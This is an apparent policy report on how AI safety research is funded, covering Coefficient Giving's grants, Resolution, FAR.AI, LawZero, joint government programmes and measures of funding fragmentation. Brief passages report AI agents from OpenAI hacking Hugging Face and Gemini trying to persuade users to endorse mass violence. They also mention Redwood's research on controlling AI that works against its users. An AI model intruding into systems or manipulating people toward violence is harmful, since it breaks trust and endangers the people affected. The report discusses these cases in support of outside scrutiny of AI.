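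Coefficient made this process faster in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion for the year and counts its biosecurity grants separately. The $1 billion therefore seems to be for AI alone, although Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general. If it is for AI alone, 54% is a better estimate of Coefficient's share of the field in 2026 than 48%.

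Coefficient finds grantees itself, which saves applicants a lot of wasted work. The Alignment Project's 800 applicants, by contrast, may have spent 10,000 hours on their proposals, mostly for nothing. But Coefficient's investigators can overlook people they have never met, a problem that open calls help with. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that an open call in 2025 helped raise its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million to $157 million. In the letter, chief executive Alexander Berger also warns that a funder with a strong plan of its own can start treating grantees almost as subcontractors.

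### Other people's money

Coefficient Giving turned its programmes into funds that other donors can pay into when it changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It modelled them on the Lead Exposure Action Fund, in which twelve partners committed over $125 million to reduce lead poisoning. Philanthropists had previously spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem.

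AI safety may suit this model less well. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published seven weeks before the change of name, explained that the organization usually advised donors in this field on their own giving instead of creating central pools. A policy group that works with conservatives benefits from identifiably conservative funders, and a group working in Brussels benefits from European ones. A common fund would hide these differences. Coefficient therefore prepares a list of recommended grants for each donor who gives at least $250,000 a year, and it was advising more than 20 donors on AI. This resembles shared allocation, but without a rule for dividing the cost among donors.

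Coefficient does not publish how much of its AI money comes from Good Ventures. It directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reports that outside donors had given mostly to global health. If a quarter of the $200 million went to AI safety, outside donors supplied about 12% of the $409 million that Manifund counts for that year. If half did, they supplied 24%. Good Ventures therefore probably supplied at least three-quarters.

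The other funders that Coefficient advised on catastrophic risks seem to think for themselves, since in late 2024 they were turning down most of its recommendations. This matters because donors who take the same advice can make the same mistake, so more donors do not necessarily mean more independent opinions.

### $160 million for one new organisation

In July 2026 Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new non-profit, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient. Berger called it Coefficient's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Of this, $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

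The whole grant is about 4.4 times the Alignment Project's £27 million, and the unconditional part alone is three times that £27 million. Both comparisons use the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the project.

The Alignment Project's sixteen backers had funded 60 projects, most of them limited to £1 million and two years, but had not created a large research organisation. Resolution wants many researchers working closely together, with salaries well above what universities and non-profits pay and enough computing power for AI systems to do part of the theoretical work. A team with the average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 could not attempt this.

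Coefficient also confirmed the grant quickly, six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project announced its winners 23 weeks after its deadline. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Alignment Project had to choose among 800 applications, while Coefficient was judging one team with a well-known leader. Several of the project's backers could have made a similar grant together, but they would first have had to agree on the amount, the conditions and who would supervise it.

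The conditional part limits Coefficient's risk, because Coefficient can keep up to a third of the money if Resolution can't find good researchers. But the two conditions that Resolution describes concern its growth, not whether the research succeeds. With $52 million at stake, Resolution has a reason to hire faster than it otherwise would.

Coefficient had fewer outside checks than the Alignment Project, which has a separate review panel. A grant this large probably received more scrutiny than a typical one, but Coefficient has not published any outside review. Manifund noted that on 1 November the grant was still missing from Coefficient's public database, as were large grants to Redwood Research and Tsimerman's institute. Resolution started with no other funder, so nobody else with money at stake could question its plans. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has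 results.

Some of the $108 million will go to other alignment researchers through Resolution's small regranting budget. Outside researchers may therefore seek Coefficient's money from the people who ran the Alignment Project.

### How a limit on one funder becomes a match

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises donors, proposes testing whether a field depends too much on one funder by asking whether another could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. For Coefficient's largest grantees, this would be hard. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, is due more than $70 million over two years. That is about $35 million a year, over half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give to all its grantees in 2026.

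Dependence can also affect what grantees do before a funder leaves. Lewars has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. He acknowledges that his advisory firm and small fund could gain from his argument. He also gives the case against it, noting that good grantmakers are scarce, that new foundations may poach them from old ones, and that two funders sometimes make large grants to the same organisation by mistake.

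Grantees can protect themselves by limiting how much they take from one source. GiveWell decided in 2013 to ask Good Ventures for no more than 20% of its operating budget. Two years later, GiveWell (2015) kept that limit for its work on top charities but allowed 50% for the Open Philanthropy Project, which later became Coefficient. The two areas each made up about half of GiveWell's costs, so the overall limit rose from 20% to about 35%. Funders can set limits too. In a call for organisations that promote effective giving, Open Philanthropy aimed to provide at most half the operating funds of established groups. It has never applied this as a general rule, and has sometimes supplied up to 95% of a grantee's income.

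Suppose an organisation could use $4 million a year and Coefficient is willing to pay for all of it, but the organisation refuses to take more than 50% of its income from one funder.

| Given by others | Given by Coefficient | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0M | $1.0M | $2.0M |
| $1.1M | $1.1M | $2.2M |
| $2.0M | $2.0M | $4.0M |
| $2.1M | $1.9M | $4.0M |

When other donors raise their gifts from $1 million to $1.1 million, Coefficient can add another $100,000. Coefficient describes this dollar-for-dollar increase as an implicit match. The match ends at $4 million, because the organisation then has all the money it can use and each further outside dollar replaces one of Coefficient's.

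If a grantee accepts at most a share *s* of its income from one funder, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets that funder give up to *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars more. That amount is 25 cents with a 20% limit and $2 with a two-thirds limit. A stricter limit makes the grantee more independent but reduces how much the funder can give for each dollar raised elsewhere.

The extra money for the grantee is not always extra money for the field, since Coefficient might have spent it on another project. Suppose a dollar does twice as much good at this organisation as in Coefficient's next-best AI grant. The outside dollar is worth 2, and the Coefficient dollar it releases adds 1 by moving from a use worth 1 to a use worth 2. The total is three times the good done by Coefficient's next-best dollar, or four times if Coefficient would otherwise have left its dollar unspent for lack of staff.

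This reasoning helps explain why Coefficient Giving claims it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Coefficient also knows of good projects that Good Ventures does not want to fund. The claim is plausible, but Coefficient made it while recruiting donors and did not show its calculations.

Coefficient has occasionally made formal matching offers, giving grantees one dollar for each dollar they raise elsewhere. In 2023 it offered the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund two dollars for each outside dollar, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. Coefficient had previously paid all the operating costs of EA Funds, which ran both funds, and wanted them to become more independent. Under a two-to-one match, the dominant funder still supplies two-thirds of the matched money, but outside donors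 determine how much it pays.

The EA Infrastructure Fund adopted a default policy of not supporting organisations that planned to seek renewed funding from Open Philanthropy. It worried about duplicating the larger funder's work and raising a grantee's total funding above the level Open Philanthropy had deliberately chosen. The policy reduces accidental overlap but makes it harder for those grantees to find a second funder.

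A charity can meet a limit on reliance on one funder while still depending on one donor's money. A US tax test for charities measures how much of their support comes from the public. A Coefficient grant counts as public support if it comes through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but not if Good Ventures' foundation pays it, even though the same couple may have supplied the money. Similarly, a grantee with money from both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has two funders but may still depend heavily on Moskovitz's fortune.

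Other funders are also useful because they disagree with Coefficient. Coefficient admits that it was slow to see how far advances in AI had raised the value of technical safety research. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that work. That fund could not match Coefficient's budget, but it could support some teams until Coefficient changed its mind.

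### Five funders for FAR.AI

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team and train at least 20 fellows a year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists FAR.AI's main supporters as Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

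FAR.AI argues that having several funders protects its independence and would help it survive a change in the funding climate, but it does not say how much each gave. If Coefficient gave $25 million of the $30 million total, FAR.AI would depend on Coefficient's decisions nearly as much as an organisation with one funder. An average grant from the AI Safety Fund's second round, about $475,000, would be less than 2% of the total. Coefficient also supports the Georgetown centre, so some of that centre's money may have originally come from Coefficient.

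FAR.AI doesn't say how much it cost to raise money from five sources, but Coefficient's practices allow a rough estimate. An investigation takes about 20 hours of an applicant's time, and Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* allows some teams to compensate rejected applicants at up to roughly $250 an hour. If all five funders asked for as much time, FAR.AI would have spent 100 hours, worth $25,000 at that rate, or less than 0.1% of what it raised. Even with ten times as much work for reports and renewals, the cost would be under 1%.

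The same work is a serious burden for a small project. A researcher who needed $50,000 and approached five funders this way would spend time worth half the grant. Separate bilateral grants are therefore a reasonable way to fund a large institute, but not a few months of one person's work.

Direct grants also let funders pay for different parts of an organisation. In the first half of 2026, FAR.AI received another $500,000 from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. The money pays for tests of whether AI models manipulate people, which the European Union's AI Office needs to enforce its rules. Founders Pledge could support this work without judging the rest of FAR.AI's plans. Earlier tests by FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026),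 Google cut how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points after FAR.AI disclosed the finding.

### What happened when funders left

The FTX Future Fund was a large new foundation that depended on money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2022 it quickly made grants for AI safety and other work on the long-term future. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that it would probably not honour many of its promises. Some organisations later had to return money they had received from the fund.

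Lewars points out that FTX's collapse did enormous damage even though FTX supplied only a small part of the money in its field. The harm to each grantee depended on how much of its own income came from FTX, so an organisation that got half its income from FTX lost that half, however small FTX's share of the field was. A 50% limit would have let such an organisation keep operating on a reduced budget, but would have helped less if it had to repay money it had already spent.

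Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 was smaller and more orderly. It stopped funding several areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and decided not to enter new causes for the time being (Berger, 2024, *An update from Good Ventures*). Coefficient had told the affected grantees beforehand, and Berger apologised to them for the unwelcome surprise. The new areas that Good Ventures declined included research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. A commenter on the update also listed wild animals, invertebrates and gene editing among the areas losing funding.

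A funder can remove most of a field's funding with a small cut to its own budget. If Good Ventures supplied $4 million of the $5 million spent on a subject and then withdrew, the subject would lose 80% of its funding, while Good Ventures' budget would change by less than 1%. This is more likely in unusual subjects, because few other funders support them.

Coefficient softened the effect by looking for other donors, which it could do because it is separate from Good Ventures. Good Ventures later became willing to consider funding work on digital minds again, but a researcher who had already left for another job might not have come back.

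The two cases differ most in how much warning grantees had. When Coefficient's farm animal team decides not to renew a grant, it often funds the grantee for a final year at the same level, though Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* does not guarantee this. Guaranteeing a final year to every large AI grantee would cost Coefficient little unless it left the field, and would give grantees time to look for another funder.

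### The OpenAI Foundation

If Coefficient did leave, the OpenAI Foundation would be one of the few funders large enough to replace much of its money. The foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI, but had set no timetable when it made its first grants, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. In 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. By late September it had approved over $750 million in grants and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures Manifund cites from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy.

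Much less is known about the OpenAI Foundation's AI safety grants, which it had still not listed by 1 November. It has published no way to apply for one. The AI resilience funding it was finalising in June also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people. The foundation has been more open about its grants to community groups. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports an open call that led to $40.5 million for 208 organisations, an average of about $195,000 each.

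Without a list, other funders can't tell which safety projects still need money. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) quotes Berger as saying that the two organisations overlap in several areas and try to share notes. This may stop them from paying for the same work, but it does not help smaller funders who are not included in those exchanges.

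Independence is a harder problem for the OpenAI Foundation, because a grantee that found a serious flaw in OpenAI's models could reduce the value of the foundation's stake in the company. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has joined its board, which adds expertise but does not remove the financial interest. Coefficient has tried to avoid a similar conflict. When it and Good Ventures invest in AI companies, they give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. The OpenAI Foundation could not easily do the same, because its wealth comes from OpenAI.

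Funding from outside the AI companies matters most when one of them needs someone to examine its failures. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, so it did not need OpenAI's approval to keep operating.

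New donors may not provide the same protection. Berger estimated that public share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to around $40 billion a year in new philanthropy across all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices. A grantee that received 20% of its funding from each of five funders would satisfy any ordinary limit on reliance on a single funder, but if all five held their wealth in AI shares, a crash could make them cut their grants at once.

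## Governments: joint projects and parallel national programmes

Tax revenue depends less on AI share prices than an AI founder's fortune does, but voters and finance ministries expect a country's money to do some good at home, which founders rarely demand. Europeans use the term *juste retour*, or fair return, for the principle that a country's contribution should be spent on its own researchers or firms. Two governments that want the same research therefore have to agree on where to spend the money as well as what to spend it on.

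### Canada and Germany back LawZero

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million (roughly US$220 million) to LawZero, the Montréal non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, which had already won a much smaller grant from the Alignment Project. The sum is about six times the size of the whole Alignment Project and larger than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

| | Canada | Germany |
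|---|---|---|
| Promised | CAD 150M | €100M |
| Minister who announced it | Evan Solomon, artificial intelligence | Karsten Wildberger, digital affairs |
| What LawZero will have there | Headquarters and a dedicated computing system | A new office in Berlin |
| Stated use of this share | None given separately | Research and development at the German site |

The German and Canadian shares don't quite add up to the reported total. *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute, treats Germany's €100 million as half of CAD 300 million. But TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts €100 million at over CAD 160 million, which would bring the total to more than CAD 310 million. If Germany has fixed its share in euros, LawZero's budget in Canadian dollars will change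 with the exchange rate.

The announcement by LawZero (2026) gives no period or conditions for the funding. The amount is "up to" CAD 300 million, so the governments may pay less, but LawZero does not explain what would lead them to do so. Resolution, by contrast, published how much of its grant was unconditional and what the rest depended on. Solomon and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, made the Canadian side of the announcement without naming the department that will pay.

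It is also unclear who will check LawZero's work for the two governments. LawZero has an advisory council and an independent board of directors, chaired by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation. Members of the two bodies include the former prime ministers Jacinda Ardern and Stefan Löfven. A board can make sure that an organisation is well run, but the funders also need specialists who can tell whether Scientist AI, the system LawZero is building, is getting closer to working. Canada and Germany both have AI safety institutes that could do this together, so that LawZero would not have to report to each government separately.

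In December 2025 Canada and Germany set up a Digital Alliance, which the Government of Canada presented as a way to raise productivity in both countries (*Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies*, 2025). On 14 February 2026 the two ministers signed a declaration that named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation. Five days later, Solomon announced that Canada had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). The lab was then raising money to grow to over 200 staff.

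The two governments promised money seven months after the declaration, whereas Coefficient confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after its first conversation. But the governments had to agree with each other, and LawZero could start work without waiting for them because Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Gates Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and other private funders had already backed it. In effect, these funders paid for a trial period that let the governments look at a working organisation before committing far larger sums.

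The funders call this joint funding; this report's term for it is co-funding by agreement. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the two governments have pooled their money in one account or given anyone the power to redirect it to another grantee.

### Is this fair return?

The evidence of fair return is strong for Germany. Its digital ministry told AFP that the German money will support research and development at LawZero's new German site. This is close to the definition, although the ministry did not publish the contract and may allow exceptions.

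The Canadian case rests more on inference. LawZero plans to build its computing system in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. In the same announcement, Solomon speaks of building AI "on Canadian terms" and Joly of supporting good jobs. Their remarks explain why the arrangement appeals to Canadian politicians but do not show that Canada required the system to be built there. LawZero is based in Montréal and might have built it in Canada anyway.

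The wider agreement between Canada and Germany also has an economic purpose. In February they launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, and *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists "shared economic benefit" among the alliance's aims.

Germany has asked for a fair return more explicitly in another deal. In November 2026 the news report *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* described Germany's plan to buy a stake in Cohere, a Canadian AI company that is merging with the German firm Aleph Alpha. Germany would pay one euro and receive extensive special rights. Cohere would commit to helping make Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment there. Canada put about €1 billion into the merged company. The Cohere deal is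 industrial policy and has little to do with safety research, but the same German minister promoted both deals in Montréal that September.

The effect of a location rule depends on what LawZero would have done without it. Suppose the €100 million lasts five years and a researcher in Berlin costs €200,000 a year, including an office and support staff. The German money would then pay for 100 people, half of the 200 that LawZero wanted to employ. If LawZero had planned a Berlin office of 20, it would have to move the centre of its organisation to Berlin or find something else to buy there. LawZero would have much more freedom if the rule let the German site pay for its use of the computers in Canada. Computing can easily cost more than salaries, so this detail could matter more than any other in the contract.

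With a second site, LawZero can also recruit people who would not move to Montréal, and European officials would have its researchers nearby. However, a team working on one system has to coordinate across six time zones.

According to BetaKit, LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from pressure by markets and governments, but two governments will now probably supply most of its money. Since each pays about half, neither can easily dictate to LawZero alone. However, both governments want technological sovereignty, and LawZero now promises in its announcement to improve it in both countries. A finding that Scientist AI worked best when combined with an American company's model would therefore be awkward for both funders, though scientifically useful.

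### What fair return costs in a competition

Fair return affects where a single grantee does the work, and it can also change who wins when many teams compete for money. The best evidence comes from ERA-NET, a European Union scheme that has helped national research agencies run joint calls since the early 2000s.

Most agencies chose the virtual common pot described earlier, in which each country pays only its own winners, rather than a real common pot or the mixed form with added European Union money. In an example with three countries, North brings €1 million to the call, South €2 million and West €3 million. Each project has partners in two countries, and each partner costs €0.5 million. A panel has given each of eight proposals a score out of 10.

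| Rank | Partners | Score | Virtual pot | Real pot | Mixed form, with €1.5M added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North, West | 9.5 | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 2 | North, South | 9.2 | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 3 | North, West | 9.0 | No | Funded | Funded |
| 4 | South, West | 8.7 | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 5 | North, South | 8.4 | No | Funded | Funded |
| 6 | North, West | 8.1 | No | Funded | Funded |
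| 7 | South, West | 7.6 | Funded | No | Funded |
| 8 | South, West | 7.0 | Funded | No | No |

In the virtual pot, North's money runs out after the second project. The third-ranked proposal fails because nobody can pay its northern partner, while the eighth is funded. West ends the round with €1 million it cannot spend. In the real pot, the full €6 million goes to the six highest-ranked proposals.

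West and South may still dislike the real pot. Northern researchers get €2.5 million from it, although North paid in only €1 million. West gets back €2 million of its €3 million, and South €1.5 million of its €2 million. The European Space Agency, which has a written fair-return rule, measures such imbalances by dividing a country's share of the contracts by its share of the contributions. A country that gets back its share scores 1. In a simple version of this measure, North would score 2.5, South 0.75 and West 0.67.

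Suppose West responds by contributing €1 million less next time. A real pot of €5 million would fund the top five proposals, with an average score of 8.96. The virtual pot also funds five, but their average is 8.4, so merging the money would still produce better research. If the countries withdrew €2 million in total, the real pot could fund only four projects, and the virtual pot might be the better choice.

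A weaker version of fair return does much less damage than the strict one. If every country had to get back at least 75% of what it paid in, the only change to the real pot would be funding the seventh proposal, which scored 7.6, instead of the fifth, which scored 8.4. West would then get €2.5 million and South would still get €1.5 million.

The mixed form avoids the argument by adding a funder that will pay for winners wherever they live. In the example, €1.5 million from the European Union pays for three northern partners. The call can then fund the top seven projects, two more than the virtual pot, and spend another €0.5 million of West's money that would otherwise have gone unspent. The Union's share of the total is 21%. Under the 2014–2020 version of ERA-NET, the Union paid up to a third of a call's cost.

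The virtual pot also changes whom applicants choose as partners. Two of the five proposals with a partner in North win money, compared with all three of those without one. Next time, a sensible researcher in West will look for a partner in South, even if the best person for the work is in North. Researchers in countries with small research budgets therefore win less money and become less attractive as partners.

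### What the European evaluations found

Official evaluations of ERA-NET were fairly positive about cooperation. Agencies learned how their neighbours chose and managed projects, and researchers worked with foreign partners whom a national programme would not have funded. Smaller countries could benefit most, since their own programmes could rarely support a large team in a specialised subject.

The evaluators were less happy with the administration. Each agency had its own rules on who could apply, which costs it would pay and when it could sign a contract. A project with partners in four countries could start only when the slowest of the four agencies was ready. Newer members of the European Union also took part less than older ones, partly because they had less money and fewer staff to run the calls.

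The evidence on research quality is weaker. The evaluations relied heavily on surveys of the agencies and researchers involved, who had good reasons to like the scheme. A stronger test would spend several years comparing proposals that failed only because a national budget had run out with the lower-ranked ones that won in their place. If the first group did better work with other funding, the difference would measure how much research quality is lost under the virtual pot. If there was no difference, the panel's ranking probably did not mean much, and fair return would barely reduce research quality. That is quite possible near the middle of a ranking, where reviewers often disagree.

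Virtual pots suit AI safety less well than most subjects ERA-NET covered, because so many AI safety researchers live in the United States and Britain. A virtual pot among a dozen other countries would have no money for most of the experienced teams, since few of them work in those countries. Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project worked because Canada has strong AI researchers. In a country with two or three qualified applicants, the same rule would force the call to fund them or leave the money unspent.

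### Separate pledges with one headline

Governments often announce their national programmes together. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose first members were nine countries and the European Union, met in San Francisco. The network published a shared research agenda on synthetic content (images, sound, video and text made by AI), and the American hosts announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of such content.

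| Government | Pledge | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency, USAID | $3.8M in one fiscal year | Safe and responsible AI in countries receiving American aid, including research on synthetic content |
| South Korea | $1.8M a year for four years, $7.2M in all | Detecting and preventing the risks of synthetic content |
| Australia, through its national science agency, CSIRO | About $1.4M a year | Finding and reducing the same risks |

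Some private foundations also joined. The headline figure is hard to interpret because it combines pledges that cover different periods. The American and South Korean pledges total $11.0 million only if one counts all four years of South Korean money. For the first year, the three governments promised a total of about $7 million. The American pledge also covered a much wider subject than synthetic content, so the amount for the agenda itself was smaller still.

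The governments did not pool any of this money. Each pledge went through a national agency with its own rules, and there was no joint call for researchers to apply to. In this report's terms, these were bilateral programmes with a common topic. The shared agenda could still have reduced duplication if the agencies had divided its questions among themselves, but they announced no such division.

It is difficult to find out what the pledges paid for. The American share was in danger within two months, when the new administration froze foreign aid, and by July 2025 USAID had stopped operating as a separate agency. That year, researchers at Australia's CSIRO and South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University reported that none of 16 leading detectors could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. Australia and South Korea had promised to support this kind of work, and they did it together without a common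 fund, but it is unclear whether any of the pledged money paid for it.

The loss of the American money is an argument for keeping pledges separate, since USAID's closure did not stop the South Korean or Australian programmes. It is also an argument for paying early, because a promise to spend through a government's own agency depends on that agency and its budget surviving. If the United States had transferred its $3.8 million to a common fund in November 2024, the fund could have spent it even after USAID closed.

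Since then the network has mostly organised joint tests of AI models, in which each institute uses its own staff and budget. It does not seem to have announced a second round of research funding as large as the first. Joint testing suits the network better than funding research, because the institutes employ people who can run tests but mostly do not control large research budgets. Science ministries and research councils, which are not members, control the larger sums.

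Canada's contribution of up to CAD 1 million to the Alignment Project was also small, although the Government of Canada (2025) promised it would bring economic growth and safer AI. Canada's share of the LawZero funding is 150 times as large. A government is evidently more willing to spend on a joint project when the main grantee is in its own country.

### Joint programmes inside one country

The question of fair return between countries does not arise when all the funders belong to one country, but they still have to settle who reviews the proposals and who pays.

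The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that pays for much of the country's university research, started its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme offered $20 million for research on AI systems that remain safe in situations their designers did not foresee. Applicants had to explain how they would establish that a whole system was safe, not just that it performed well on average. The NSF announced the first $10.9 million of awards that autumn.

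Proposals went through the NSF's ordinary merit review, in which outside scientists assess them and agency staff decide which to fund. The government and the philanthropists shared the cost. The philanthropists got a trusted review system without building one, and reached university researchers who watch for NSF calls and had never heard of Open Philanthropy. They gave up the freedom to back an unusual person on one investigator's judgement, which is how Coefficient makes most of its grants.

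They may also have paid more for overheads. The NSF pays overheads at a rate each university has negotiated with the government, often more than 50% of direct costs, while Coefficient limits universities to 10%. On an $800,000 award, a rate of 55% leaves about $516,000 for research, and a rate of 10% leaves about $727,000. The real gap is usually smaller, because universities charge the higher rate on only some of their costs. Still, a foundation that sends its money through a government programme should expect to fund somewhat less research per dollar, in return for the government adding its own money.

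AI Forge brings together the NSF, the military research agency DARPA and the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan had called for a programme by the same three bodies, led by DARPA, to research ways to understand the inner workings of AI models, keep them under control and make them resistant to attack.

At DARPA, a programme manager sets a technical goal, chooses teams with some advice and can end a project that falls behind. The NSF relies more on outside reviewers and usually lets researchers follow their own plan until the grant ends. In a joint programme, the choice between these methods matters more than how the agencies split the funding, because Congress provides the money for both. DARPA's method suits a well-defined task, such as defending a model against a known kind of attack, while the NSF's is better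 for open questions, where a manager cannot yet define success.

Unlike the other two, the standards institute's centre tests companies' models and can tell researchers which problems it encounters in practice. It can do this without paying for any of the grants.

### When should a government keep its money?

The usual argument for national control is accountability. A parliament that votes for a budget can summon the minister who spent it, but not the manager of an international fund in another country. This assumes that the parliament can see what the minister has spent, which is not always true. The German article *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* found that only three of more than 80 lines in the digital ministry's part of the 2027 core budget clearly concern AI. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation examined the whole 2026 core budget and could identify only about €125 million as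 definitely for AI, out of some €800 million in AI-related lines. If the LawZero money were spread over five years, it would come to €20 million a year, a noticeable sum beside that €125 million, but a member of parliament might still struggle to find it. Even if no parliament could summon its manager, a common fund that published every grant would be easier to follow.

Local capacity is a better argument for national programmes. A government needs people who understand advanced AI when it writes laws, buys software or responds to an attack, and it cannot borrow them from an international fund during a crisis. Germany founded its own AI safety institute in June 2026 to assess the risks of AI and examine laws for emergencies, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The government also wanted the institute to improve exchange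 with other countries. In November the Greens asked parliament to turn it into a capable and independent testing body, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). They also asked for common international safety standards in the motion, so they evidently see no conflict between national expertise and international cooperation.

Security limits what governments can share. A test of whether an AI agent could break into a country's electricity network may reveal weaknesses in that network, and few governments would let a foreign review panel read the results. This limit applies to only part of safety research. A proof about how a model learns contains no such secrets, and any country can use it once it is published.

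Sovereignty is the vaguest of these arguments and perhaps the most popular. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises citizens "safe, reliable, and sovereign AI", but safety and sovereignty can conflict. If the safest system available were foreign, a government would have to choose between them. A programme meant to deliver both may also be hard to stop when its research results are poor, because it will still be providing jobs and computers.

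The case for merging budgets depends partly on their size. Solomon told the Montréal conference that no country could take on a project like LawZero alone, according to Unternehmen-Heute. This is an exaggeration, since one American foundation promised Resolution a sum of the same order. The claim is more plausible for countries with smaller AI budgets. If a serious attempt costs CAD 300 million and two governments have CAD 150 million each, separate national projects would both be too small to work. Co-funding can solve that problem without a common fund, as long as both governments want to support the same grantee.

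A merged budget helps more when there are many possible grantees and the best ones are unevenly spread, as in the example of North, South and West. It also lets researchers submit one application and follow one set of rules. Governments already accept a version of a merged budget when they let the European Union spend part of their taxes on research, in sums far larger than any discussed here for AI safety.

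The choice between joint projects and parallel national programmes should depend on the kind of work. Testing that involves state secrets, and the staff who advise ministers, belong in national institutes, and some overlap between those institutes is acceptable because it gives each country its own experts. Research that anyone can use after publication is better suited to a real common pot. Guaranteeing each country perhaps three-quarters of its contribution back would make such a pot easier to defend at home, and in the example the guarantee changed only one winner. Aid donors, who often tie their contributions to particular countries or purposes, have much longer experience of the combined effects of such restrictions.

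## What foreign aid shows about fragmentation

Dozens of governments and agencies may give aid to the same poor country, each with its own projects and rules. Economists and political scientists have studied for more than twenty years whether countries do better with few donors or many. Their data cover more than a hundred countries over several decades, and no comparable record exists for research grants.

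### Two ways to count donors

The usual measure of fragmentation is one minus the sum of the donors' squared shares of a country's aid, or 1 − Σ*s*<sub>i</sub>², where *s*<sub>i</sub> is donor *i*'s share. This index equals the probability that two dollars of aid picked at random came from different donors. It is zero when there is a single donor and approaches one as the number of donors giving equal amounts grows.

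For four equal donors, the index is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If one donor supplies 70% and three others supply 10% each, it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.03) = 0.48. Some researchers instead count donors or add up the shares of the largest three, and these measures can give very different results.

| Donors' shares | Number of donors | Share of the largest three | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with 25% each | 4 | 75% | 0.75 |
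| One with 70%, three with 10% each | 4 | 90% | 0.48 |
| One with 70%, thirty with 1% each | 31 | 72% | 0.51 |

The third country has the most donors, but the first country's aid is the most fragmented according to the index. The number of donors matters to a minister who has to receive 31 delegations, but the index matters more to one who wants a donor with enough at stake to take charge. The index for AI safety funding was about 0.46 in 2025 and 0.67 in 2026, based on Manifund's figures.

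How fragmented aid looks also depends on where donors are counted. Carlitz and Ziaja (2024), in *Harmony or Cacophony?*, counted 27 health donors in Nigeria and 19 in Sierra Leone. But each Nigerian state had only two to eight donors, while each district of Sierra Leone had eight to eighteen. A district health officer in Sierra Leone therefore dealt with more donors than a Nigerian counterpart.

### Why small donors may damage a government

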